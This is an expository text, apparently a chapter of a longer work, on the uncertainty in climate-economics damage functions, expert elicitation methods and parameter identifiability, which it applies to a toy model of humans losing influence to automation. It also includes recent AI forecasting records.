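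In DICE, the loss grows with the square of the warming. For the latest version, *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) adds three parts to estimate the loss at 3°C. A survey of published studies gave 1.6% of output, and a single study of tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, gave another 1%. Barrage and Nordhaus added 0.5% by their own judgement for effects that nobody has quantified reliably. The total is 3.1%, nearly twice the figure in the 2016 version, and almost half of it comes from the tipping-point study and that judgement.

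The calibration consists of one number, the 3.1% loss at 3°C, and an assumption about the curve's shape. Because the curve starts at zero and has only a squared term, that number determines the loss at every other temperature. At 4.5°C, for example, the loss is 3.1% × (4.5/3)², or about 7%.

### Two curves that fit the same evidence

Weitzman wrote the damage function from the 2008 version of DICE as follows, where T is the warming in degrees Celsius since pre-industrial times:

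loss = 1 − 1/(1 + (T/20.46)²)

By this formula, the world loses half its output only at 20.46°C. Weitzman (2012), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, considered the losses at high temperatures far too low and added a term:

loss = 1 − 1/(1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754)

He chose the two new parameters to match his own judgement that the loss would be 50% at 6°C and 99% at 12°C. For 12°C he drew on a study of heat stress, which found that over half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, about six hours of exposure would be fatal. Two targets determine two parameters exactly, so the fit at those points is no evidence that the curve is right.

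| Warming | DICE, 2008 version | Weitzman | DICE, 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 2.5°C | 1.5% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 4°C | 3.7% | 8.9% | 5.5% |
| 6°C | 7.9% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 12°C | 26% | 99% | 50% |

At 1.5°C, roughly today's warming, Weitzman's curve and the 2008 curve differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point of world output, which is too small to detect in any economic statistics. The choice between a loss of 8% and a loss of 50% at 6°C therefore depends on judgement, however good the data on present damages become.

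### What the choice does to policy

Weitzman applied both curves to a greenhouse gas concentration of 750 parts per million, about the level that some models' gradual policies would reach. He made a mid-range assumption about how likely extreme warming is and found a 19% chance of losing more than half of consumption with his own curve, compared with about 0.1% with the quadratic curve. A government that used the quadratic curve would see little reason to avoid that concentration.

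Barrage and Nordhaus tested a different change, replacing their damage function with one about three times as high. The higher function comes from a 2017 review by Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner, who argued that earlier reviews had counted some estimates more than once and ignored differences in method. Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), an earlier draft with the same title, gives the most detailed results. The policy in each column maximises welfare given that column's damages.

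| | Standard damages | Higher damages |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of output at 3°C | 3.1% | 9% |
| Cut in emissions by 2050 | 40% | 67% |
| Carbon price in 2060, per ton | $148 | $330 |
| Warming in 2100 | 2.7°C | 1.9°C |
| Social cost of carbon in 2020, per ton | $53 | $132 |

The social cost of carbon is the total harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide, and governments use it to decide which regulations are worth their cost. In the published version, it is $50 with the standard damages and $124 with the higher damages. Limiting warming to 2°C passes the cost–benefit test only with the higher damages.

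Both of these functions are quadratic, so their curves differ in height but not in shape. Botzen and van den Bergh (2012), in *How sensitive is Nordhaus to Weitzman?*, changed the shape by putting Weitzman's approach to damages into DICE, and found that the best path of emissions cuts was very sensitive to the change.

Some substitutions change the result much less. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (2022) estimates damages separately for four sectors. Replacing these estimates with two functions from reviews of the literature changed the social cost of carbon by between −18% and +11%. But reviews of the same literature share its omissions, so a narrow range like this may understate the uncertainty.

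The discount rate, which determines how much future losses count today, can matter even more than the damage function. In the published version of DICE-2023, the social cost of carbon for 2020 is $32 with a discount rate of 5% a year and $485 with a rate of 1%. The choice of discount rate is partly ethical, and better estimates of damages would not settle that part.

### Are damage functions made up?

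In 2013 Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accused modellers of inventing their damage functions with no theory or data to support them. He argued that the models give a false impression of precision, and that a modeller can get almost any result by choosing the inputs. He thought it more honest to ask directly how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it might be. Weitzman agreed, writing that "all damage functions are made up—especially for extreme situations", but he still used them to show how much the results depend on which function the modeller chooses.

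Modellers reply that governments have to balance the cost of cutting emissions against some estimate of damages. Barrage and Nordhaus add that a model can clarify a trade-off, such as between consuming now and consuming later, without copying the world in detail. They calibrated their damage function only for warming up to 4°C, and their draft attaches a "warning label" to its use at higher temperatures. According to Dietz and Stern, Nordhaus regards the part above 3°C as a placeholder.

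The draft defends this limited range on the grounds that temperatures stay within it for the first hundred years. Yet in its scenario of unchanged policy, warming reaches 3.8°C in 2100 and 5.4°C in 2150. The value of any climate policy depends on the damage it prevents, so calculating it requires loss estimates from the part of the curve covered by the warning. This defence is convincing for comparing two policies that both keep warming below about 3°C, but much weaker for judging how bad it would be to do nothing.

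### Estimates from the weather

Researchers have tried to base damage functions on more data. One early method compared hot places with cool ones and treated the difference in output as the effect of warming. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) objects that differences between regions at one time are not evidence of what would happen if temperatures rose everywhere. For instance, a hot region today can buy food from cooler ones, and global warming would change that trade. Comparisons between oil states and other countries raise a similar problem.

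A newer method compares each country with itself in hotter and cooler years. In 2015 Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel applied it to data from 166 countries from 1960 to 2010. They found that economic growth was highest at an average annual temperature of about 13°C and fell increasingly fast above that. They projected that unchecked warming would reduce average world income by about 23% by 2100. When *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test* (2020) put their estimates into DICE, the best policy limited warming to about 2°C, well below what the original versions of DICE recommended.

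Projected income depends on whether warming lowers the level of income or its growth rate. Suppose one degree of warming reduces growth by a percentage point in the first year. If growth then returns to its old rate, income stays about 1% below its earlier path. If growth remains a point lower, income is nearly 40% below that path after 50 years. First-year income is the same in both cases. In standard DICE, warming reduces each year's output but doesn't slow productivity growth. Dietz and Stern modified DICE so that warming also damages the sources of growth, and allowed for steeper damages and a more sensitive climate. With these changes, the model's results supported strong emissions cuts.

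Richard Newell, Brian Prest and Steven Sexton tested in 2021 whether the data could settle such choices. They estimated 800 plausible versions of the equation linking temperature to output on part of the data and checked each version's predictions on the rest. Many different versions predicted about equally well, including some in which temperature had no effect. Among the best-predicting versions in which warming affects growth, the 95% range for world output in 2100 ran from a loss of 84% to a gain of 359%. Those in which warming affects only the level of income gave losses centred on 1–3%. Uncertainty about the equation mattered far more than the margin of error around any single coefficient.

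Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig argued in a 2024 working paper that country-level studies miss most of the damage from warming. Such studies usually remove whatever affects all countries in the same year, so that a worldwide recession is not mistaken for an effect of the weather. But this also removes the effects of a year that is hot worldwide. Bilal and Känzig used global temperature instead and estimated that 1°C of warming lowers world output by about 12%, several times more than earlier studies had found. They argue that global temperature is more closely linked than local temperature to extreme events such as storms and heavy rain. But there is only one global observation a year, so a few decades of data contain few independent episodes, and some of those coincide with oil crises or recessions.

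### The retracted *Nature* study

Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz divided countries into regions to try to get more information, and projected in *Nature* in April 2024 that climate change would reduce world income by 19% within 26 years. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* reports that a network of central banks and financial supervisors based its estimates of economic damage on the study. Kotz, Levermann and Wenz retracted the study on 3 December 2025.

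Critics had found two problems with the study. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that one group found anomalies in the data for Uzbekistan. The study had projected a loss of 62% of world output by 2100, about three times earlier estimates. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss was close to those estimates.

The other problem concerned the margin of error. Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, examined the part of each region's growth that the model did not explain. This unexplained growth had an average correlation of 0.65 between regions of the same country, because a recession or a change of government affects them all, but almost no correlation between different years in the same region. Kotz and colleagues had allowed for correlation between years but treated regions as independent.

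This greatly exaggerates how much the data can show. The study had about 20 regions per country. For weather that affects a whole country equally, 20 regions with a correlation of 0.65 carry as much information as

20/(1 + 19 × 0.65) ≈ 1.5

independent regions. After correcting for this, Schötz found no significant effect of average annual temperature. The original study had concluded that damages under high and low emissions would become distinguishable in 2049. With the correction, they remained indistinguishable until at least 2100.

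The authors accepted the main criticisms and revised the analysis, which lowered the estimated loss from 19% to 17% and widened the margin of error. The Potsdam Institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) explains that *Nature* considered the changes too large for a correction, so the authors would submit a new version for review.

Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still ignored strong correlations between distant places in the same economic zone. The authors replied that correlations weaken with distance. Evidence from *Rethinking Climate Econometrics* (2025) supports Schötz on this point, because growth rates have an average correlation of 0.36 between European Union countries that do not share a border, but only 0.15 between neighbouring countries worldwide.

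### What carries over to social couplings

The problem of shape also applies to the three-system example. Suppose the coupling strength rises with the economic loss x, as 0.03 × (1 + (x/0.4)²), instead of staying at 0.03. These numbers are invented, like the others in the example. When people have lost 5% of their economic influence, the resulting political loss is 0.152 percentage points a year with the rising coupling and 0.150 with the constant one. No survey of political influence could measure that difference. But at an economic loss of 60%, the political loss is 5.9 points a year instead of 1.8.

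The rising coupling also changes the long-run result. With a recovery rate of 0.10, it creates a threshold like the one in the bistable model. Above an average loss of about 33%, losses keep growing even after the push from automation stops. A modeller who estimates a coupling from the early years of automation should therefore try several shapes for the coupling that fit those years and report how the conclusion changes, as some climate economists now do. *On the optimality of 2°C targets and a decomposition of uncertainty* (2021), for example, runs one model with three damage functions, taken from DICE, from Howard and Sterner, and from Burke and colleagues.

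The problem of correlated regions also applies to AI, and may be more serious there. A few companies supply the leading AI systems, and a new system can reach most countries within weeks. Comparing all 27 members of the European Union after such a release would give a researcher far fewer than 27 independent cases, because the members share laws, markets and technology.

The greatest difference from automation is that climate economists can measure the cause. Thermometers record temperature on the same scale everywhere, and physics links it to emissions. The climate part of an integrated assessment model can therefore be accurate even when the economic part is not. The 1992 version of DICE projected 1.17°C of warming by 2015, and the actual figure was about 1.15°C. Barrage and Nordhaus call DICE's history of output projections "a complete disaster", although part of the error comes from a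 later change in how they convert currencies. Automation has no comparable measure, so Jones and Tonetti had to ask a chatbot what share of tasks machines had taken over. Researchers also have no agreed scale for human influence.

Weather also alternates between hot and cool years for reasons unrelated to a country's economic policy, so researchers can observe the response many times. But firms choose when to automate, often because wages are high or workers are scarce, and those conditions may themselves affect politics. Automation also seldom reverses, so researchers rarely see a society become less automated.

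Short interruptions in access to AI are the closest equivalent to the weather shocks that climate economists study. Italy's data protection authority, for example, blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023. Researchers can use such episodes to study how people work without a tool they had begun to rely on. But even in climate economics, the response to one hot summer is an uncertain guide to the effects of decades of warming, because over that time farmers can change crops and governments can run out of money. Researchers would learn even less from a few weeks without a chatbot about how a government treats its citizens once it no longer needs their labour.

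## Can expert judgement fill the gap?

Experts can give a range for each coupling strength, and their answers show how far they disagree. But nobody can yet check how well they predict the effects of full automation. Structured expert elicitation refers to methods for collecting such judgements as probabilities. Scientists have used it to study nuclear accidents, volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets, where data are also scarce.

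### From answers to parameters

The organisers first choose the experts. For a 2018 study of ice sheets, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues looked for scientists who had published on the subject in roughly the previous five years, with a mix of ages, genders and specialisms (*Ice sheet contributions to future sea level rise from structured expert judgement*, 2019). They wanted at least six experts and thought more than 20 would add little.

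The organisers then ask about quantities that someone could in principle observe, because few people have intuition about a coefficient such as k. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, recommend describing a thought experiment, which is a measurement that is possible but impractical. Each expert usually gives a median and the 5th and 95th percentiles, which enclose a 90% range.

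For the coupling from the economy to politics, the question might be: "Suppose automation cuts a democracy's labour share from 60% to 54% and it stays there. After ten years, how many points will the country have lost on a 100-point democracy index as a result?" If economic influence is proportional to the labour share, people have lost 10% of it. If the index measures political influence, and culture stays the same, the three-system example predicts a political loss of

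0.10 × k × (1 − e^(−10r))/r

Suppose an expert's median answer is 2.5 points. If the recovery rate r is 0.10, k is about 0.040, below the critical coupling of 0.05. If r is 0.05, k falls to 0.032, but the critical coupling falls to 0.025, so losses keep growing. The organisers therefore need to ask about recovery too. They could ask, for example, how much of the political loss people would regain within ten years if the labour share returned to 60%. An answer of 63% implies an r of 0.10, and 39% implies 0.05.

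For larger models, statisticians use probabilistic inversion, which searches for parameter distributions that make the model's output match the experts' answers. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments* applies it to a model of the Antarctic ice sheet. Treating the experts' answers as a normal distribution gave a 90% range of 14 to 55 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2100. Adding geological and instrumental data moved only the lower end of that range, by one centimetre. Treating the same answers as a uniform or beta distribution changed the projections considerably, especially at the extremes.

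### Cooke's classical model

Some experts judge their own uncertainty much better than others. The classical model, which Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s, measures this with calibration questions from the experts' field. The experts do not know the answers, but the organisers already do or soon will.

An expert's three percentiles divide the possible answers into four bins, and the true answers should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If N is the number of questions, s the share of true answers in a bin and p the expected share, the model computes

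T = 2N × (sum over the bins of s × ln(s/p))

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large, according to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. With ten questions, about one true answer should fall outside the expert's 90% range. If one true answer falls below the range, one falls above it, and the rest split evenly around the median, the expert scores 0.83. With two on each side, the score is 0.10, and with three on each side, it is 0.002.

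The model also scores informativeness, which is higher when an expert concentrates probability on a narrow range. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. In the ice-sheet study, informativeness varied about threefold between experts while calibration varied by a factor of millions, so an expert could not gain much weight by giving narrow ranges that were wrong.

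The chi-squared calculation assumes that the calibration questions are independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that related questions lower the scores of well-calibrated experts, because one surprise can push many answers out of range together. In simulations, a test that should have rejected 5% of perfectly calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three social-science studies, 18–21 questions carried about as much information as 11–13 independent ones. A panel on AI would have the same problem if most of its questions concerned the effects of a few model releases.

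### Weights or discussion?

The simplest alternative is to give every expert the same weight. Other methods rely on experts learning from one another. In Delphi, experts answer in rounds, usually anonymously, and can revise after seeing a summary of the group's answers. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts meet, give individual judgements, discuss their differences and agree on a probability distribution. If they can't agree, the facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer of the discussion would believe.

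*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) compared three of these methods in an elicitation for planning a clinical trial of a test for motor neurone disease. Equal weighting, the classical model and SHELF all beat the individual experts, and SHELF did best. A single elicitation is weak evidence about which method works best in general.

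Cooke and his co-authors had much more data, from 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. They repeatedly set the weights using about 80% of a study's questions and tested them on the rest. The classical model beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. Its combined distributions were more informative but somewhat less well calibrated. Their average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting and the 0.5 that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average.

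The comparison is probably still biased towards the classical model, because the test score is calibration times informativeness, the same product that sets the model's weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raises this objection to an older set of studies, in which the classical model beat equal weighting 44 times out of 45. Those studies also tested the model on the same questions that had set its weights, a fault the newer tests avoid.

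When a coupling is near its critical value, a narrower range helps only if it contains the true value. A researcher should therefore also report the result with equal weights, and treat a conclusion that holds only under performance weights as provisional.

### The ice-sheet study

Bamber and colleagues held two-day workshops in the United States and Britain with 22 experts. They asked how much snow accumulation, meltwater runoff and ice discharge in Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica would each contribute to sea level. The questions covered four dates up to 2300 and warming of 2°C and 5°C by 2100. Specifying temperatures instead of emissions kept disagreements about climate sensitivity out of the answers. A panel on social couplings could likewise specify how far automation has gone, so that disagreements about AI timelines would not affect its estimates of k.

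Even with quantities this well defined, two experts misread the questions. One used different definitions of the processes and the other mistook the baseline, so the team dropped their answers. Misunderstandings would be more likely with a concept like political influence.

Of the remaining 20 experts, only the eight with a calibration score above 0.01 on the 16 calibration questions received any weight. The published median estimate of the ice sheets' contribution by 2100 was 26 centimetres with 2°C of warming and 51 centimetres with 5°C. The 95th percentiles were 81 and 178 centimetres. Giving the eight experts equal weights would have raised the 178-centimetre figure by only 9 centimetres.

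The two workshops also allow a partial check on the method. With weights optimised separately for each panel, the European median for 5°C was 42 centimetres and the American one 48, before the team added the existing rate of ice loss. The 95th percentiles were 198 and 157. The panels agreed well on the middle of the distribution but less well on the extremes, which matter most for planning.

The team also asked the experts how the processes were related. For example, if discharge exceeded their 95th-percentile estimate, how likely was runoff to exceed their 95th-percentile estimate for it? *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* (Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke, 2024) later calculated the chance that ice sheets would raise sea level by more than two metres by 2100 with 5°C of warming. The chance was 1% if the processes were independent and 4.8%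 with the links the experts described.

Estimating social couplings requires the same kind of question. In a loop between the economy and politics where both recover at 0.10, losses run away if the product of the two couplings exceeds 0.01. Suppose an expert gives each coupling a lognormal distribution with a median of 0.06 and a 95th percentile of about 0.116. The chance of runaway losses is 3.5% if the two couplings are independent and 10% if they are always high or low together. An expert who thinks one missing safeguard would strengthen both couplings should say so, because separate ranges don't show whether the couplings are related.

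### When experts disagree about the outcome

Suppose three experts estimate k at 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.01. The recovery rate is 0.10, so the critical coupling is 0.05. Automation directly adds 0.01 a year to the loss in each of the three systems, and all three start with no loss.

| Expert's estimate of k | Average loss after 20 years | Average loss after 40 years | Expert's probability that k is above 0.05 |
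|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 14% | 20% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 0.07 | 31% | 99% | 98% |

The average k is 0.05, which gives a loss of 40% after 40 years, even though one expert expects the loss to level off at 25% and another expects people to lose almost everything.

Averaging the experts' percentiles is also misleading. It produces a distribution centred on 0.05, with a 68% chance that k lies between 0.04 and 0.06. Averaging their probabilities puts that chance at 33%, because two of the three experts think a value in that range is unlikely. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which overlaps with neither. Cooke and colleagues call averaging percentiles a common and rather severe mistake. Across their 49 studies, averaging the experts' medians produced errors typically 1.46 times as large as taking the median of the equally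 weighted distribution.

Researchers should therefore run the model separately with each expert's distribution and combine the outcomes. Even then, the combined probability of runaway losses is 50%, which a reader could mistake for shared ignorance when two of the experts are nearly certain of opposite outcomes. The combined probability also depends heavily on how the experts are weighted. Weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, from the most optimistic expert to the least, give 26%, while reversing them gives 74%.

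The ice-sheet study had a similar split. The two experts with the best calibration scores together received 58% of the weight, but one expected an average rise of 79 centimetres and the other 43. Their scores did not show which of them was right. A report on k should print each expert's distribution and reasons next to the combined distribution. If the optimist is assuming that elections will keep working and the pessimist is not, investigating that assumption would be more useful than studying the average.

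### The record on AI

Forecasts of AI capability mostly concern s, the push from automation, and its timing. They give little information about k, but they show how well experts have anticipated AI so far. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record on earlier questions) and 89 experts. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with events.

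| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The participants expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. Individuals did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the trend. The institute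 points out that many questions concerned rare events or variables that change slowly, which favours simple rules.

Economic predictions, such as those in the 2026 survey by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, are harder to grade because most concern years still to come. Hinton's 2016 advice about radiologists overestimated how fast AI would replace workers, so it erred in the opposite direction from the benchmark forecasts. The tournament's 2030 questions will be a better test because they include labour-force participation in rich countries and software's share of the US economy.

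The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has made errors in both directions. Its *AI 2027* scenario described AI automating its own development during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure later revised to 75%. In April 2026, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change and somewhat more confidence.

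Less than three months later they changed their forecasts sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive model forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. They also now give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

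A model of social change that used the project's August automation date would have needed a different date in November. One surprise does not prove that the August forecast was badly calibrated, and METR's figure is also partly a judgement, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Other forecasters also reconsidered. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now sees a risk of AI takeover within a year and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, while many others remain sceptical. Several of these revisions respond to the same METR report, so they do not independently confirm it.

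### Does skill carry over to unseen social effects?

Within a field, skill at judging uncertainty seems to last from one question to the next. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that any remaining differences between "experts" were due to chance. The real panel's average calibration exceeded that of 95% of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected if skill did not exist.

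But that evidence shows that skill carries over between similar questions. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about long-run risks, including those from AI. Accurate forecasters may still be better judges of the long run, but they hold much the same range of views as everyone else, so giving them more weight would not settle the disagreement.

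A panel on full automation would have to take its calibration questions from societies that still need workers. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* warns that experts tend to be overconfident, and that the conditions for good elicitation are hard to meet for something never observed. Kurowicka and colleagues reply that scarce data and unvalidated models are normal in risk analysis. They argue that a subjective probability only describes an expert's uncertainty, so experts can't refuse to give one because the true probability is unknown. This is a good reason to ask experts for probabilities, but it does not make those probabilities accurate.

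*Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) applied the classical model to Brexit, which had no precedent. Shops would still sell food for money after Brexit, so the experts could use much of what they knew about prices. Full automation would remove more of the conditions that experts' knowledge depends on. Organisers could partly test how experts handle this by asking about past cases in which a relationship broke down, such as what happened to democracy in an oil state the experts don't know well after it nationalised its oil industry. Experts who set their ranges too narrowly on those questions would probably do the same for full automation.

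### Language models as experts

A panel of AI models could answer far more questions than a panel of people, which would make its calibration easier to measure. Ten questions are too few to measure calibration well. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgements, more than any human panel would have time to make.

*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to several language models. The weights gave the best balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though not the best result on every measure. They helped most when the panel included unreliable models. Majority voting and equal weights were competitive when all the models were strong. The test used questions with known answers, so it does not show that the models can forecast.

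The answers to calibration questions may also be in the models' training data, so organisers would need questions whose answers became known only after training. Agreement between models would be weaker evidence than agreement between people who had worked separately, because developers train different models on much of the same text. That text also contains no observations of full automation.

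## How many parameters can sparse data identify?

Sparse data can usually identify a few combinations of a model's parameters, but not each parameter separately. A parameter is structurally identifiable if error-free data covering as long a period as necessary would determine its value. It is practically identifiable if the available data determine it precisely enough to be useful. Longer or more accurate records can make a parameter practically identifiable only if it is structurally identifiable.

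### A loop with one observed system

Suppose economic losses cause political losses, political losses cause cultural losses, and cultural losses cause economic losses, with no other links:

dE/dt = s − rE + cC

dP/dt = aE − rP

dC/dt = bP − rC

E, P and C are the fractions of influence that people have lost in the economy, politics and culture, and a, b and c are the three couplings. All three losses start at zero, and automation pushes only on the economy. Researchers know the push, s = 0.01, and the recovery rate, r = 0.10, but they measure only the economic loss, E.

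An economic loss changes politics in proportion to a, then culture in proportion to ab, then the economy again in proportion to abc. The economic data therefore depend on the couplings only through their product. The loop gain is G = abc/r³, and losses keep growing if G is above 1. The table shows two imaginary countries with the same product.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Economy to politics, a | 0.08 | 0.20 |
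| Politics to culture, b | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Culture to economy, c | 0.075 | 0.10 |
| Loop gain | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Long-run economic loss | 25% | 25% |
| Long-run political loss | 20% | 50% |
| Economic loss after a 20% cut in any one link | 19% | 19% |
| Economic loss after subtracting 0.01 from a | 21% | 23% |
| Economic loss after subtracting 0.01 from b | 22% | 17% |

The economic loss is the same in both countries in every year, so even perfect economic data could not distinguish them. The data would show that the loop does not run away. They would also show the effect of weakening any link by 20%, because that always lowers the product by 20%. They would not show the effect of subtracting 0.01 from a link, which depends on the link's initial strength. Nor would they show whether people end up losing a fifth of their political influence or half of it.

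*Identifiability results for several classes of linear compartment models* (Meshkat, Sullivant and Eisenberg, 2014) describes a general version of this result, which Meshkat and Sullivant had proved earlier. Pharmacologists use such models to track how a drug moves between organs. If they inject the drug into one compartment and measure only that compartment, under certain conditions they can find the product of the rates around each loop, but not every individual rate. In one example with three compartments and seven parameters, even perfect data determine only five combinations of the parameters. The 2014 paper proves that injecting the drug into more compartments, or measuring more of them, can make every rate identifiable.

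### How much ten or twenty years can show

The loop gain, G, is structurally identifiable, but it may take decades to estimate. After ten years, the economic loss is 6.4% if G is 0.6 and 6.6% if G is 1.2. After 40 years, the two figures are 13.6% and 18.4%. A disturbance has to pass through politics and culture before it returns to the economy, so the feedback has almost no effect on the economic loss in the early years.

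Fisher information measures how much the data can show about a parameter. If measurement errors are independent and have standard deviation σ, the information about G is

I = (sum over all measurements of (dE/dG)²)/σ²

where dE/dG is the change in the predicted economic loss per unit change in G. The standard error of the best estimate is about 1/√I. With one measurement a year and an error of half a percentage point, I is 0.27 after ten years and 31 after twenty. If the true gain is 0.6, the 95% interval after ten years runs from zero to above 4. After twenty years it runs from about 0.25 to 0.95, which just rules out runaway losses. This assumes that researchers know the push and the recovery rate exactly. If they had to estimate those too, the interval would be wider.

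With several parameters, the Fisher information is a matrix, and each of its eigenvalues measures how tightly the data constrain one combination of parameters. If we use the logarithms of a, b and c as the parameters, so that changes are proportional, the eigenvalues after twenty years are 34, 0 and 0. The eigenvalue of 34 corresponds to raising all three couplings by the same percentage, and the zeros correspond to changes that leave their product unchanged, such as raising a and lowering b by the same factor.

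### Sloppy models

In models with many parameters, the eigenvalues often differ enormously. Researchers call such a model sloppy. Its behaviour depends strongly on a few "stiff" combinations of parameters and hardly at all on the rest.

In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (2007), Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues examined 17 published models of biological processes such as metabolism and daily rhythms. The models had from about ten to more than 200 parameters, and all 17 were sloppy. In all but one, the largest eigenvalue was over a million times the smallest, so the parameters could move more than 1,000 times as far in the loosest direction as in the stiffest for the same change in the model's behaviour. The team also calculated that fitting the models to ideal data, with 100 times as many data points as parameters, would still leave many parameters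 in most of the models with an uncertainty above 100%.

A model can make good predictions even when the data constrain its parameters poorly. One of the 17 models describes how rat cells respond to growth factors, and an earlier team had fitted its 48 parameters to 68 data points. The 95% interval for every parameter spanned more than a factor of 50. Yet the model made precise predictions about what would happen if researchers blocked part of the signaling network, and experiments confirmed some of them.

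Measuring the parameters one by one would have been much less efficient. One of these predictions involved 24 parameters, and Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated that researchers would have to measure all 24 to within about 25% to make it usefully precise. For about 18 of the 24, knowing just that one parameter only to within a factor of 1,000 would probably make the prediction useless, even if the other 23 were measured to within 25%. Similarly, if a researcher takes each social coupling from a different historical study, one badly known coupling could spoil the forecast. Fitting the whole model to data on how the three systems changed together might constrain the forecast better, even if it left every coupling uncertain.

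Naumann-Woleske, Knicker and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration of the Parameter Space in Macroeconomic Models*, found that a simulation of many interacting firms and several standard macroeconomic models are also sloppy. In the simulation, estimating the loosest combination of parameters as precisely as the stiffest would take about 100,000 times as much data. Changing the parameters along the stiffest combinations led towards the nearest abrupt change in behaviour, such as a switch from high to low unemployment. Similarly, in the loop, the one combination that the data identify also determines whether losses run away.

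The output of the standard models, however, depended mainly on the parameters that describe outside shocks, while deeper economic parameters usually had little influence. Lucas wanted economists to estimate the deeper parameters because they should stay the same when policy changes. Ordinary data may therefore reveal little about the parameters that matter most for a changed economy.

### Profile likelihood and model reduction

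Profile likelihood tests a wider range of parameter values than Fisher information, which describes the fit only near the best ones. *Identifiability, Sensitivity, and Genetic Algorithms in Bacterial Biofilm Selection Models* (2025) credits the method to Raue and colleagues, who published it in 2009. The researcher fixes one parameter at a chosen value, refits all the others and records the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the model fits. The researcher repeats this for many values of the fixed parameter. Those with a log-likelihood within 1.92 of the best form an approximate 95% interval.

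In the loop, fixing a at 0.08 gives a best fit with bc = 0.0075. Fixing a at 0.16 gives bc = 0.00375 and fits exactly as well. The profile for a is therefore flat, which *Practical unidentifiability of a simple vector-borne disease model* describes as the sign of a structural problem. With ten years of data, the profile for G has a best value but changes very little around it, which indicates a practical problem. The method requires a formula for the probability of the data, which many simulations lack.

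A modeller can respond to an unidentifiable model by simplifying it. If the modeller measures political loss in units of a and cultural loss in units of ab, the loop's equations contain only one unknown, the product abc. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) describes a method for simplifying larger models. The modeller finds the combination of parameters that the data constrain least and varies it to an extreme, where some parameters usually become zero or infinite. This leaves a simpler model with one fewer parameter, which the modeller refits before repeating the process. The method reduced the growth-factor model from 29 equations and 48 parameters to 6 equations and 12 parameters, and the smaller model could fit the same data and make the same predictions.

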